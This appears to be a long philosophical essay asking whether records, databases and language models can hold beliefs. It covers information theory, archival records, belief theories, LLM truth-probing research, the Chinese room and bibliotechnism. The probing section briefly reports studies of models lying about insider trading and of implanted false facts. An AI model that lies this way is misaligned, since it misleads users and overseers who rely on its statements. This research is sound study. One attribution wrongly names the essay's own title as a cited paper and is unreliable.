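# Records and Opinions: Whether Stored Data Can Hold Beliefs

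## What data, records, beliefs and opinions are

A record and a belief can have the same content. A hospital chart may list a penicillin allergy, and the patient's doctor may believe that the patient has one. If the patient has no such allergy, the chart and the doctor are wrong about the same thing. Yet hardly anyone would say that the chart believes anything. Philosophers disagree about why not, and their disagreement now matters in practice because people ask questions of computer systems built from enormous amounts of text and get fluent answers.

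Many differences between the doctor and the chart are irrelevant here. To find the one that makes the doctor a believer, we need to distinguish a few terms that people tend to confuse in ordinary speech.

### Data and information

Suppose the hospital's database stores the allergy as a "Y" in one column of a table. That "Y" is a datum. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* defines a datum broadly, as a difference or lack of uniformity within some context, such as a black dot on a white page or one letter where another could have stood. The dot is a datum only together with the white paper around it, and the "Y" is a datum only because the cell could have held an "N". For records, it is more useful to define a datum narrowly, as a single recorded value or mark without whatever would explain it. On its own, the "Y" might stand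 for an allergy, consent to surgery or a vegetarian lunch.

Information is data with meaning. The usual definition, which information scientists used before philosophers such as Luciano Floridi adopted it, has three conditions. There must be one or more data, they must follow the rules of some code or language, and they must mean something in it. A "Y" under the heading "Penicillin allergy" in a patient's row meets all three. Data can be information even if nobody understands them. Egyptian hieroglyphs, for example, already counted as information before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone let scholars read them. The philosopher Fred Dretske defended the bolder claim that data can have meaning even when no intelligent being produced them.

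Philosophers disagree about whether information must also be true. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, who worked out the first detailed theory of semantic information in 1952, thought it need not be. They measured the content of a sentence *s* as 1 − *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability of *s* before any evidence comes in, so a sentence has more content the more possibilities it rules out. A contradiction has probability 0 and therefore gets the highest possible score, which struck many philosophers as absurd. Floridi avoids this result by requiring information to be true. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) illustrates a drawback of this requirement with a caterer whose event will have exactly 200 guests. The caterer would much rather be told "there will be 201", which is false, than "there will be between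 100 and 200", which is true. Floridi answers that a false statement can be informative without being information. By that standard, a mistaken allergy entry is a record but not information about the patient's allergies.

### Records

A record is a lasting representation that somebody keeps so that people can consult it later as evidence. Its provenance is who made it, when, how and why.

Archivists have long disagreed about what a record is. InterPARES, a research project on electronic records, counts as a record any document that people make or receive in the course of practical work and then set aside. The archival scholar Geoffrey Yeo (2007), in *Concepts of Record (1)*, points out that many records are not documents. The Incas kept records in knotted strings and the medieval English Exchequer in notched sticks, and a helpdesk worker who types a name, a date and a subject into a database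 has made a record of an inquiry without writing a document. Yeo proposes that records are persistent representations of activities, meaning that they stand for something somebody did and outlast it. On this view, evidence is one of several uses of records, along with memory and accountability.

The proposal rightly excludes many things. Yeo, in a passage that the InterPARES Trust cites, denies that the moon's reflection in a pond is a record, even though it represents the moon, and says the same of the designs on road signs. Some evidence is not a record either. A fuel gauge gives evidence about the tank now, whereas records, in Yeo's account, always represent something in the past. So the line in the chart represents both the patient's immune system and a past event, in which somebody on the ward noted an allergy, perhaps because the patient mentioned a childhood rash.

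A record can show that someone made a claim without showing that the claim is true. Yeo (2017), in *Information, records, and the philosophy of speech acts*, gives the example of an ancient Egyptian overseer who claimed in writing to be working on every one of his assignments. A modern reader may well disbelieve the overseer, but will hardly doubt that he made the claim. Similarly, an employer who suspects half the applicants for a job of exaggerating still has a good record of what they wrote.

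### Beliefs

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude a person has when they take something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) stresses that most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head or that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. An attitude is a stance someone takes towards a proposition. One person may fear that a proposition is true, while another hopes it is and a third believes it is.

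This gives a rough first account of how the chart differs from the doctor. They share a proposition, so they can both be wrong about the same thing, but the chart seems to lack the attitude. Even that is not quite obvious, because an entry's place in the chart does a similar job. Staff treat the word "penicillin" differently under "Allergies" than under "Allergies ruled out". Much of the disagreement among philosophers is about whether a place in a file could ever amount to an attitude.

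The doctor's belief also persists while the doctor is asleep. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while its holder is thinking the thought, and dispositional the rest of the time. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can likewise be true while Corina is in bed, but only if there are conditions in which she would run one. On a common picture of memory as a warehouse, a dispositional belief is a stored representation that becomes occurrent when the thinker retrieves it, which makes it much like a chart on a shelf. But Corina's case suggests that the two differ, because a disposition is a readiness to do something, and it is unclear what a chart on a shelf is ready to do.

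One popular way to explain the readiness is by its functional role, meaning what typically causes a state and what the state typically causes. A hard drive may be plastic or steel and may work by magnetic tape or by laser, but it is a hard drive because of what it does for a computer. Functionalists say the same of belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal links that they often have in mind. Two concern how beliefs arise. Thinking over premises from which something plainly follows typically produces belief in the conclusion, and looking at a thing in good light typically produces beliefs about how it looks, as when the doctor sees hives on a patient's arm. The other two concern what beliefs cause. A doctor who believes that a different antibiotic would cure the infection safely, and who wants that, will typically intend to prescribe it. A doctor who believes that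 the patient is allergic will typically say so, given a reason to speak sincerely.

The word "typically" matters in all four, because a doctor who keeps quiet out of tact still holds the belief. The chart entry also has causes and effects, since someone typed it and it may set off a warning on the pharmacy's screen. So the functionalist cannot dismiss the chart just because it is a chart, and has to say which links are missing and how many of them a belief can do without.

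Actions can also mislead us about what someone believes. A doctor who thinks an old record of a penicillin allergy is probably wrong may still avoid penicillin, because a mistake could be serious and another drug will work. Philosophers call this acceptance, a decision to treat a question as settled for some practical purpose. The doctor accepts the allergy without believing in it, but people can also believe something without accepting it. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's example, a person believes that a ladder is steady but will not take this for granted until they have checked. Belief does not have to be all or nothing, either. Many philosophers describe degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone who thinks a patient is three times as likely to have an allergy as not has a degree of belief of 0.75.

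### Opinions, and records of opinions

This broad use of "belief" is technical. An early draft of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Belief* (2002), notes that philosophers use the word for anything a person thinks is so, whereas in everyday English it may suggest a considered view on some broad and important topic, as in "religious beliefs". "Opinion" is a better word for something narrower, a view that its holder endorses in words and can be asked to defend or give up. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave some weight to this distinction between belief and opinion. The doctor believes that the floor of the ward will hold, but has probably never had an opinion about it. The doctor's view that the patient's childhood rash came from a virus and not from the drug is an opinion, and a colleague can ask for the reasons behind it.

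When people write down an opinion, they create a record of it. A diary may still contain the sentence "I think the government will fall by Christmas" long after the diarist has changed their mind or died. A survey table shows how many respondents gave each answer on a certain day, and it remains correct even if they all change their minds the following week.

British data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, so it has had to distinguish the accuracy of a recorded opinion from the accuracy of the record. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator until the Information Commission took over its functions on 30 September 2026, advised that a record of an opinion need not count as inaccurate merely because the person it concerns disputes the opinion, or because the opinion is "later proved to be wrong". In its main example, a doctor makes an initial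 diagnosis that further tests refute. The record of the diagnosis stays accurate because the doctor did hold that opinion at the time.

Under the guidance, the record must make clear that it contains an opinion and, where appropriate, whose opinion it is. If the opinion turns out to rest on inaccurate data, the organisation should note that too. The record's accuracy therefore depends largely on its stating where the opinion came from. If the patient does not have lupus, "Has lupus" is false, but "Dr Khan's diagnosis on 3 March: lupus" is still true if that was Dr Khan's diagnosis. When tests rule out lupus, Dr Khan should drop the opinion, but the hospital should keep the entry and, as the ICO's advice to the public in *Your right to get your data corrected* recommends, put the final findings beside it.

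Not everyone accepts this as law. *Why the accuracy principle should apply to opinions*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejects the idea that only proven facts can be accurate or inaccurate, and argues that the legal duty does and should cover opinions themselves. This is a reasonable concern for someone whose file contains a damaging, mistaken judgement that the organisation has recorded faithfully. The distinction between an accurate record and an accurate opinion still holds, because the disagreement is about which kind of accuracy the law should protect.

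The ICO also says that some data resembles an opinion without being one. A credit score, it says, is not a lender's opinion of a customer, because it comes from a statistical analysis of the customer's data rather than anybody's subjective judgement. Lenders nonetheless use the score much as they might use a colleague's judgement. The rule is reasonable for a regulator classifying records, but it would be contentious as a general principle, because it would rule out in advance that a statistical system's output could ever express the system's own opinion.

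### Language models

The statistical systems that matter most here are language models, neural networks that developers train to continue text. A neural network consists of layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a number called a weight. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how training sets the weights. Given text such as "To be or not to", the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. They then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples of requests and good responses, and on people's rankings of its answers, until it follows instructions and holds a conversation. The text that a user supplies is the prompt, and the model extends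 it one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next. The weights normally stay fixed during this process, so it helps to distinguish the model from an instance, which is the model together with the particular text it is working from. One set of weights can serve many conversations at once. If a user types "I am allergic to penicillin", the sentence is present only in that instance, whereas whatever the model retains about penicillin in general is in the weights, which every instance shares.

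A language model is hard to compare with a record such as a chart. It can reproduce some passages of its training text word for word, as a record would, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models also write sentences that appear nowhere in that text. Philosophers' views on whether models have beliefs range from calling the idea a category error to holding that models literally answer questions and have the beliefs that answering requires.

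### Proposed marks of belief

Philosophers have suggested a number of things that the doctor might have and the chart lack:

- The doctor has the content stored in the right way, in a mind and not merely on a page.
- The doctor's thoughts have a meaning of their own, while ink and database entries mean something only because people have given them a meaning.
- There are reasons behind the doctor's view, and a grasp of the circumstances, which a bare entry may have lost or never had.
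- What the doctor believes feeds into further reasoning, and combines with what the doctor wants to produce action.
- Treating the doctor as a rational believer is the best way to explain and predict what the doctor will do. Nobody needs to treat a chart that way to know what will be in it tomorrow.
- A negative allergy test tends to change the doctor's mind, but the chart stays the same until somebody edits it.
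- A colleague can ask the doctor to justify the view or withdraw it. Socrates complains in Plato's *Phaedrus* that written words, when questioned, only ever give the same reply.

Some philosophers hold that if a notebook is reliably at hand and its owner is used to trusting it, what is written there can be part of what the owner believes.

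## Whether storing a sentence amounts to believing it

The sentence "this patient is allergic to penicillin" can be stored in a doctor's memory and on a patient's chart. Many philosophers accept something close to the view that a belief is simply a sentence stored in a mind, which would make location the only difference between the two cases. But they have had to add a good deal to this view, because people also remember many sentences they do not believe.

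### The belief box

Representationalists hold that believing something, at least in the central cases, involves having a representation of it in one's head. Jerry Fodor, one of the most prominent representationalists, thought that these representations were sentences in a "language of thought", an inner code shared by the whole species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with an imaginary robot. Its memory contains a machine-language sentence that translates as "the chemical formula for water is H2O". When asked which elements make up water, the robot looks up the sentence, processes it along with other relevant sentences, and produces a suitable answer, much as Fodor thought people do.

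On this theory, a stored sentence is a belief only if it plays the right role. Its owner must be able to recall it when reasoning about anything it is relevant to, and to use it when working out how to get what they want. Philosophers often say that such a sentence is in the "belief box", which is shorthand for playing this role.

The theory needs the box because the same sentence can be in someone's head in several ways. A doctor may remember a sales representative's claim about a new drug and doubt it. A doctor may also suppose that a patient's rash came from a virus to work out what would follow. If storage were enough for belief, nobody could remember a claim and doubt it.

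A printed book fails the test more clearly. It may contain thousands of sentences, but it never infers a third from two others, and it has no aims for them to serve. The chart entry that triggers a pharmacy warning is a slightly harder case, because it plays a small part of a belief's role. In this theory, then, whether something is a belief depends mostly on its role, and it is fair to ask whether the stored sentence matters at all.

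### Beliefs that nobody stored

Nearly everyone believes that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, though almost nobody had the thought before reading Dennett's example. People also believe that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, fewer than 11, and so on without end, and a brain cannot store a separate sentence for each of these beliefs.

Representationalists usually answer by dividing beliefs into explicit and tacit ones. Someone explicitly believes that there are eight planets if a representation with that content is in their belief box. They tacitly believe whatever they could swiftly derive from what is in the box, including that there are fewer than 11 planets. The derivation has to be swift because otherwise anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would already believe every theorem that follows from them, including some that took mathematicians centuries to prove.

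But swiftness is a matter of degree, as Hartry Field and, in 1986, William Lycan noted. Most people see at once that 8 is less than 1,000, need a few seconds to see that 17 × 6 is 102, and need paper to see that 1,739 × 286 is 497,354. Belief doesn't stop at any obvious point in this series. Many useful distinctions have blurred edges, so this does not refute the account, but it means that a full list of the sentences in someone's head would not settle what that person believes.

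Robert Audi's 1994 paper *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* draws a different line, between having an inactive belief and being ready to form a new one. The sleeping doctor already believes that the patient has an allergy, even though the belief is inactive. If asked whether the patient weighs less than a grand piano, the doctor would immediately say yes, but the question may produce that belief rather than uncover it. The distinction is useful because some people form an opinion on almost any question the moment they hear it, and it would be strange to credit them with all those opinions in advance.

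Audi's distinction lets a representationalist say that people have a finite number of beliefs, all of them stored, and a great many dispositions to acquire more. This is plausible for the thought that zebras don't wear overcoats, which affects nothing anyone does until the subject comes up. It is less plausible for the doctor's belief that the floor of the ward will hold. The doctor relies on the floor at every step, and a belief that guides action seems to be more than a readiness to believe.

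Another solution is to drop the assumption that the mind stores sentences. Some philosophers think it stores something more like a map. A single map of the solar system shows that there are fewer than 9 planets and fewer than 10, with no separate entry for either. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from every town at once, much as learning one fact seems to change many beliefs without effort. However, a single map cannot easily show a contradiction, such as a river that is both north and south of the same mountain. People do hold inconsistent beliefs, and a medical chart can record a penicillin allergy on one page and "no known allergies" on the next.

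The hardest case for equating belief with storage comes from computer chess. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes Dennett's account of a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the rival program contained no such rule, nor any explicit instruction from which it could be derived, so appealing to swift derivation does not help either. The tendency came from many other features of the program working together.

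A representationalist can reply that the program had a habit, not a belief. Most philosophers would agree about the program, but a person could have a tendency with the same structure. A doctor might consistently treat elderly patients more cautiously without ever having formulated a rule, and colleagues would naturally say that the doctor thinks old people are fragile. If the representationalist accepts that this is a belief, then storage is not necessary for belief, and the theory starts to turn into the rival view that believing consists in being disposed to behave in certain ways. If the representationalist denies that it is a belief, the best reason is probably that the tendency does not combine with the doctor's other beliefs or enter into planning, which is again a point about its role.

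### Popper's knowledge without a knower

Karl Popper thought philosophers had paid too much attention to belief. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) distinguished a first world of physical things, a second world of mental states, and a third world of the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. A book belongs to the first and third worlds. In a later lecture, *Three Worlds*, he explained that a particular volume of Shakespeare is a physical object, but editions that look quite different can be called the same book because they share a text. Popper held that books, in the sense of texts, contain objective knowledge whether or not anybody knows what is in them. His examples include tables of logarithms that a computer calculates and prints, and that may sit in libraries for years without anybody looking up most of the figures.

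Popper supported this with two thought experiments. In both, people lose all their machines and tools, along with everything they have learned, including how to use them. In the first, the libraries survive, and so does the human capacity to learn from them. Popper thought civilisation could then recover, after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are also gone, and he thought recovery would take many millennia. People have lost the same knowledge in both cases, so the difference must lie in what the books contain.

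This is a strong argument that stored content matters independently of anyone's current beliefs, but it does not show that the books believe anything. Popper held that objective knowledge is independent of anybody's belief or inclination to assent, so he put it in a different world from mental states. His first thought experiment also works only because some survivors can read. A good library holds both Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, and Copernicus's, in which it does not. A person who noticed that they believed both would be under some pressure to give one up, but the contradiction puts no such pressure on a library, and most readers would think less of a library that discarded Ptolemy.

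Many philosophers take knowledge to be a kind of belief, so they would object to the word "knowledge" and say instead that the books hold information from which readers can gain knowledge. The choice of word makes little difference to whether the books have beliefs, because whether they hold knowledge or information, they have content but no attitude toward it.

### Looking for a mark of truth in language models

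Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, made a similar point about language models in 2022. He accepted that a model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. But saying that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda is a figure of speech, and Shanahan thought the same was true of saying that a bare language model knows something, since it only works out which words are likely to follow which. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies to make one. Telling truth from falsehood might similarly help a network predict text. Finding out whether any network does this requires experiments.

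Researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, because its weights are not a list of sentences they can read. Each layer of the network produces a long list of these numbers for each token. If the network has a kind of belief box, which marks a statement as true or false, the mark should be somewhere in those numbers. A probe is a small separate program used to look for this mark. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are considering.

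To build a probe, researchers collect statements whose truth nobody disputes, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and false counterparts. They run each one through the model and copy the activations at one layer for the last token, because information in these models flows only forwards and the last token is the only one that can reflect the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mainly with a model from the company Meta, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which each such list has 4,096 numbers. They subtract the average list from each one and call the result *h*. A linear probe multiplies every number in *h* by a weight of its own, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

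*p*(true) = σ(*w* · *h*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Training adjusts the weights *w* until the outputs match the true and false labels as closely as possible. Researchers call *w*, which is a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, a truth direction. They then test the probe on statements not used in training. The usual score is the AUC (or AUROC), the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and a completely reversed ranking scores 0.

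Early results looked promising. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, including the true statement "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion". They trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, to check that the probes had found something more general than facts about animals. These probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes, but they worked on the same principle. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, the probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the topic and the layer.

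Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) managed without labels. They gave the model each statement together with its negation, and trained a probe to minimise

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²,

where *p*⁺ is the probe's output for the statement and *p*⁻ its output for the negation. The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second stops the probe from getting away with 0.5 for everything. Accuracy was often above 80%, and slightly better on average than the models' own answers, which suggested that a model could register a truth internally and still get it wrong in print. The one model in the study with the design now usual for chatbots did much worse, at 62.1%.

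Levinstein and Herrmann then tried simple negations of statements of scientific fact, such as changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At the last layer, the accuracy of probes in the style of Azaria and Mitchell fell from 82.6% to 40.8%. This is worse than chance, as one would expect if the probes often classified a sentence and its negation the same way. Even new probes trained on the original version of every test sentence and on 550 negated sentences about companies reached only 53% to 60% accuracy, depending on the layer. Probes of the kind that Burns and colleagues used reached between 50% and 57%. Some had learned to detect negation rather than truth. At the last layer, their outputs averaged 0.968 for sentences without a "not" and 0.035 for sentences with one, which satisfies the formula almost perfectly.

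Later work suggests that much of this failure was due to the models of the time. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable model tested. Success meant only an AUC above 0.5, which is a low bar. In a second, more impressive test, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a model with random weights and 1.0 on the same model with its trained weights, so the probes were detecting something the model had acquired in training.

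The choice of layer also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that probes from layers 4 to 10 scored nearly perfectly on simple statements about cities and close to 0 on the negated ones. The same kind of probe handled both in the middle layers. So a probe in an early layer may pick up a superficial feature that the network has not yet turned into anything like a judgement. This cannot fully explain the earlier failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed late layers.

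Better models do not remove a more basic problem, which is that researchers can train and test probes only on claims whose truth is settled, and the true ones are nearly always commonly believed or easy to check online. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would do just as well on the test as one that detected "true". Requiring consistency does not separate the two, because the probability that a claim is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1. This is a serious problem for systems that learn from human text, because what people commonly say is the most useful thing for them to track.

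### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein respond to these difficulties with four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The first standard is accuracy. What researchers read off the representation should mostly be true, at least on subjects where the model ought to get things right. One reason is that true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. The standard also fits an old principle of interpretation, that we cannot understand a stranger's beliefs without assuming that many of them are true. Accuracy helps to separate beliefs from other states. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies the four standards to representations of emotion inside language models, finds that accuracy has no direct counterpart for emotions.

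The second standard is coherence. A claim and its negation should not both be read as true, the readings should extend to compound sentences, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its reading. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same result. The third standard is uniformity, which means that the same method of reading should work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.

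The fourth is use, which requires the model to rely on the representation when deciding what to write. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier illustrated why this matters with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. A nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing every tip, but the uncle does not believe those forecasts or invest by them. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate information from a model that the model itself does not use. Researchers can test for use by altering the representation. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its internal reading of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

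Uniformity is the easiest of the four to question. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include it partly for researchers' convenience, and that a network might track truth piecemeal. They also accept that many theories of belief require no internal mark. They recommended looking for one because, in their view, the behaviour of language models was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That reason has weakened. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from highly capable models' answers, without looking inside the models, and used it to predict how they would respond to 16 differently worded prompts.

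Some representations found in practice meet only some of the standards. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a single direction in a large Llama model that separates true from false across definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, as well as several kinds of lying. Its accuracy ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on a test in which models lie about insider trading, which is good evidence of accuracy and uniformity. They then pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along a general direction of the same kind while it answered 1,024 factual questions. This made correct answers slightly less likely relative to wrong ones, whereas most directions that worked for only one subject made them slightly more likely. So the general direction does well on uniformity but poorly on use, and most of the narrow ones do the reverse. The result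 is only suggestive, because the effects were small and the general direction may have mixed factual truth with the model's tendency to agree with users.

A model can also fail to use correct information that it contains. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) reports that some models often answer questions involving "not" wrongly even though parts of the network process the negation correctly. Later layers override those parts with a shortcut, and switching off the components responsible makes the answers much more accurate.

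Coherence looks weak in many models. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typing errors to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*. The less a statement resembled ordinary text, the harder it was to separate true from false. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the difficulty did not come only from using a probe on wording it had not been trained on. A doctor who believed that a patient had an allergy would still believe it after reading a badly typed note that said so.

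Uniformity also has limits. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts did badly on statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany, and that probes trained on one-step sums did badly on sums with two or three steps. Their models were small, with 2 to 9 billion weights. Results are better for plain facts. *Social Priors* (2026) took one direction from a single model and applied it unchanged inside 15 models, including fine-tuned ones, with AUCs between 0.94 and 1.00. But when the threshold let only 1% of false statements pass as true, typically only half of the true ones passed.

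If these networks have something like a belief box, a model should also be able to state something without putting it in the box, as people do when they act a part. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, then probed them on beliefs from the period that are now known to be false. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the training made the character very convincing but raised the score of the old falsehoods by only 0.05. Training on harmful examples, which made a model misbehave much more widely, raised the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Other researchers have used probes similarly on implanted facts, which are false statements that they train a model to treat as true.

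The gap between what the role-playing model said and what the probe registered resembles the gap between supposing and believing. The old falsehoods complicate this comparison, because they scored 0.43 on the probe after the training and so must have scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average falsehood. Perhaps the model half believed them, but it is at least as likely that the probe was responding partly to how often people have said such things. Sturgeon and colleagues allow that their probes may track something like the likelihood of a statement appearing in text.

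## Whether the meaning of stored words belongs to their holder

Suppose researchers found a mark inside a language model that tracked truth and nothing else. A sceptic could still deny that the model believed the marked sentences. Someone who reads no Finnish could use an answer key to sort Finnish sentences into true and false, but would not come to believe any of them, because the sentences would mean nothing to that person. Many people would say much the same about the hospital chart. Their argument has three steps:

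1. A belief means something to whoever holds it. A doctor who believes that a patient is allergic to penicillin needs nobody else to interpret the thought.
2. The marks in a record mean something only because of the people who make and read them.
3. So a record holds no beliefs.

The claim about records is hard to dispute, since the chart's "Y" could have stood for almost anything. The claim about beliefs is vaguer and could mean that believers must understand their beliefs, or only that a belief's content does not depend on an outside interpreter. It is also unclear whether a computer that produces sensible answers is more like the doctor or the chart.

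### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program can never be enough for a computer to understand the symbols it handles. In his thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing. The person finds the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes in response, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, yet the person in the room still understands no Chinese. Searle said that a computer likewise handles symbols only according to their shape.

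A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book, leave the room and do all the work in their head, and would still not understand a word of Chinese. His critics think this assumes what he needs to prove, because the person might be carrying out a process that understands Chinese without understanding it themselves.

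*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) quotes a later passage in which Searle distinguished several kinds of meaning. A thirsty person's state really is about drinking. A lawn is "thirsty" only as a figure of speech. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really does mean that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way. Searle called the meaning of the person's state intrinsic, and other philosophers call it original. The sentence has derived meaning, as does the "Y" in the chart. If Searle is right about the room, anything a computer stores has derived meaning too.

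### Where human meaning comes from

Dennett replied that human meaning is derived too. He imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and goes into hibernation inside a robot. The robot must find energy and avoid danger for centuries without help, so its designer makes it able to respond to its surroundings and form its own plans. By Searle's standard, its states still have only derived meaning, because they exist to serve the sleeper's purposes. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe human bodies as machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. Dennett concluded that if the robot's origin makes its meaning derived, then ours is derived as well.

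Dennett made a related point with a drinks machine built to take American quarters. The machine also accepts a Panamanian coin, which puts it in the same internal state as a quarter does. In New York, accepting that coin is a mistake. If the owner moves the machine to Panama to collect Panamanian coins, accepting the coin is no longer a mistake, even though the internal state is the same. Dennett thought that what a person's states mean likewise depends on what they are for, and that no deeper fact settles what they mean.

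Searle's defenders can point out that the sleeper has purposes and thoughts, whereas natural selection has neither, so it can cause people to have meaningful thoughts but has no meaning of its own to give them. That seems right, and it means that human thoughts do not have derived meaning in the strict sense, which requires a thinker to supply it. But it does little to show that machines lack original meaning. If a mindless process can produce states with original meaning, a machine's states might have it too, particularly when its engineers only set up a training process and did not choose what any state would stand for.

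Cappelen and Dever reach a similar conclusion from more ordinary cases. When Alex thinks "Quarks come in three colours", her thought is about quarks because the sentence, which she learned to use from other people, was already about quarks. Even her perceptual beliefs, whose meaning may seem more original, have their content partly because evolution shaped her senses to pick up certain things. So if derived meaning ruled out belief, it would rule out many human beliefs. Searle had said that outside causes of this sort do not make meaning derived, and that he meant to exclude only mere appearances of meaning and the kind of meaning that sentences, pictures and so on have. Cappelen and Dever reply that they see no principled way to extend these exclusions to language models without also excluding people.

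This weakens the argument about the chart, though not its conclusion. Alex's belief and a sentence in a physics textbook get their content from the same public language. If Alex believes that quarks come in three colours and the textbook does not believe it, the reason cannot simply be where the content came from. The more likely reason is that Alex can use the thought, for example to wonder how a quark could have a colour, while the sentence in the textbook can only be used that way by a reader.

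### Labels in a program

Four years before Searle's article, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then treated the names as evidence of what those parts did. He suggested that they call the main loop G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anybody that it understood something.

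The same test works on a hospital database. If a technician renames the "Penicillin allergy" column G0034 and updates the rest of the software to match, the pharmacy's warning will go off exactly as before. The English words were there for the staff. Without them, the database still has a column whose contents block certain prescriptions, but that falls well short of understanding what an allergy is.

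Nobody labels the numbers inside a neural network in advance, so here the warning applies to researchers who name what they find inside. Cappelen and Dever describe how researchers might find the image that makes one part of a network most active, notice that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by detecting snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers supplied the name "snout". If neurons in the shape of Argentina became active whenever someone thought about Aristotle, this would not show that the person was thinking about Argentina. Similarly, "truth directions" might as well be called G0034 until someone shows what the model uses them for.

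### Libraries and librarians

A librarian, unlike a library, has beliefs and can tell visitors about them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that language models are a cultural technology, like printing, for passing on what people have written. They develop this into the view, which they call bibliotechnism, that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Much of their paper defends the view, and the rest raises a problem for it.

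"Records and Opinions" first distinguishes basic from derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words have basic meaning, which by definition only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can give them. The same words in the thousandth printed copy have derivative meaning, because a chain of causes connects them to what the biographer wrote. Nobody has to supervise this chain. If a loose page blew into a faulty photocopier that was making copies by accident, the copy would still be about Shakespeare.

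Bibliotechnism therefore implies that a model's words have derivative meaning or none. Models write sentences that nobody has written before, which is a difficulty for this view because a copy needs an original. Lederman and Mahowald address this difficulty by starting with simpler programs and working up to language models.

A program could pick single words at random from a collection of texts and print them one after another. Each "Shakespeare" it printed would refer to the poet, just as the name does in the photocopy, but the whole string would nearly always be gibberish. If the string by chance read "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald judge that the words would not form a meaningful sentence, any more than sand does when the wind blows it into the shape of one.

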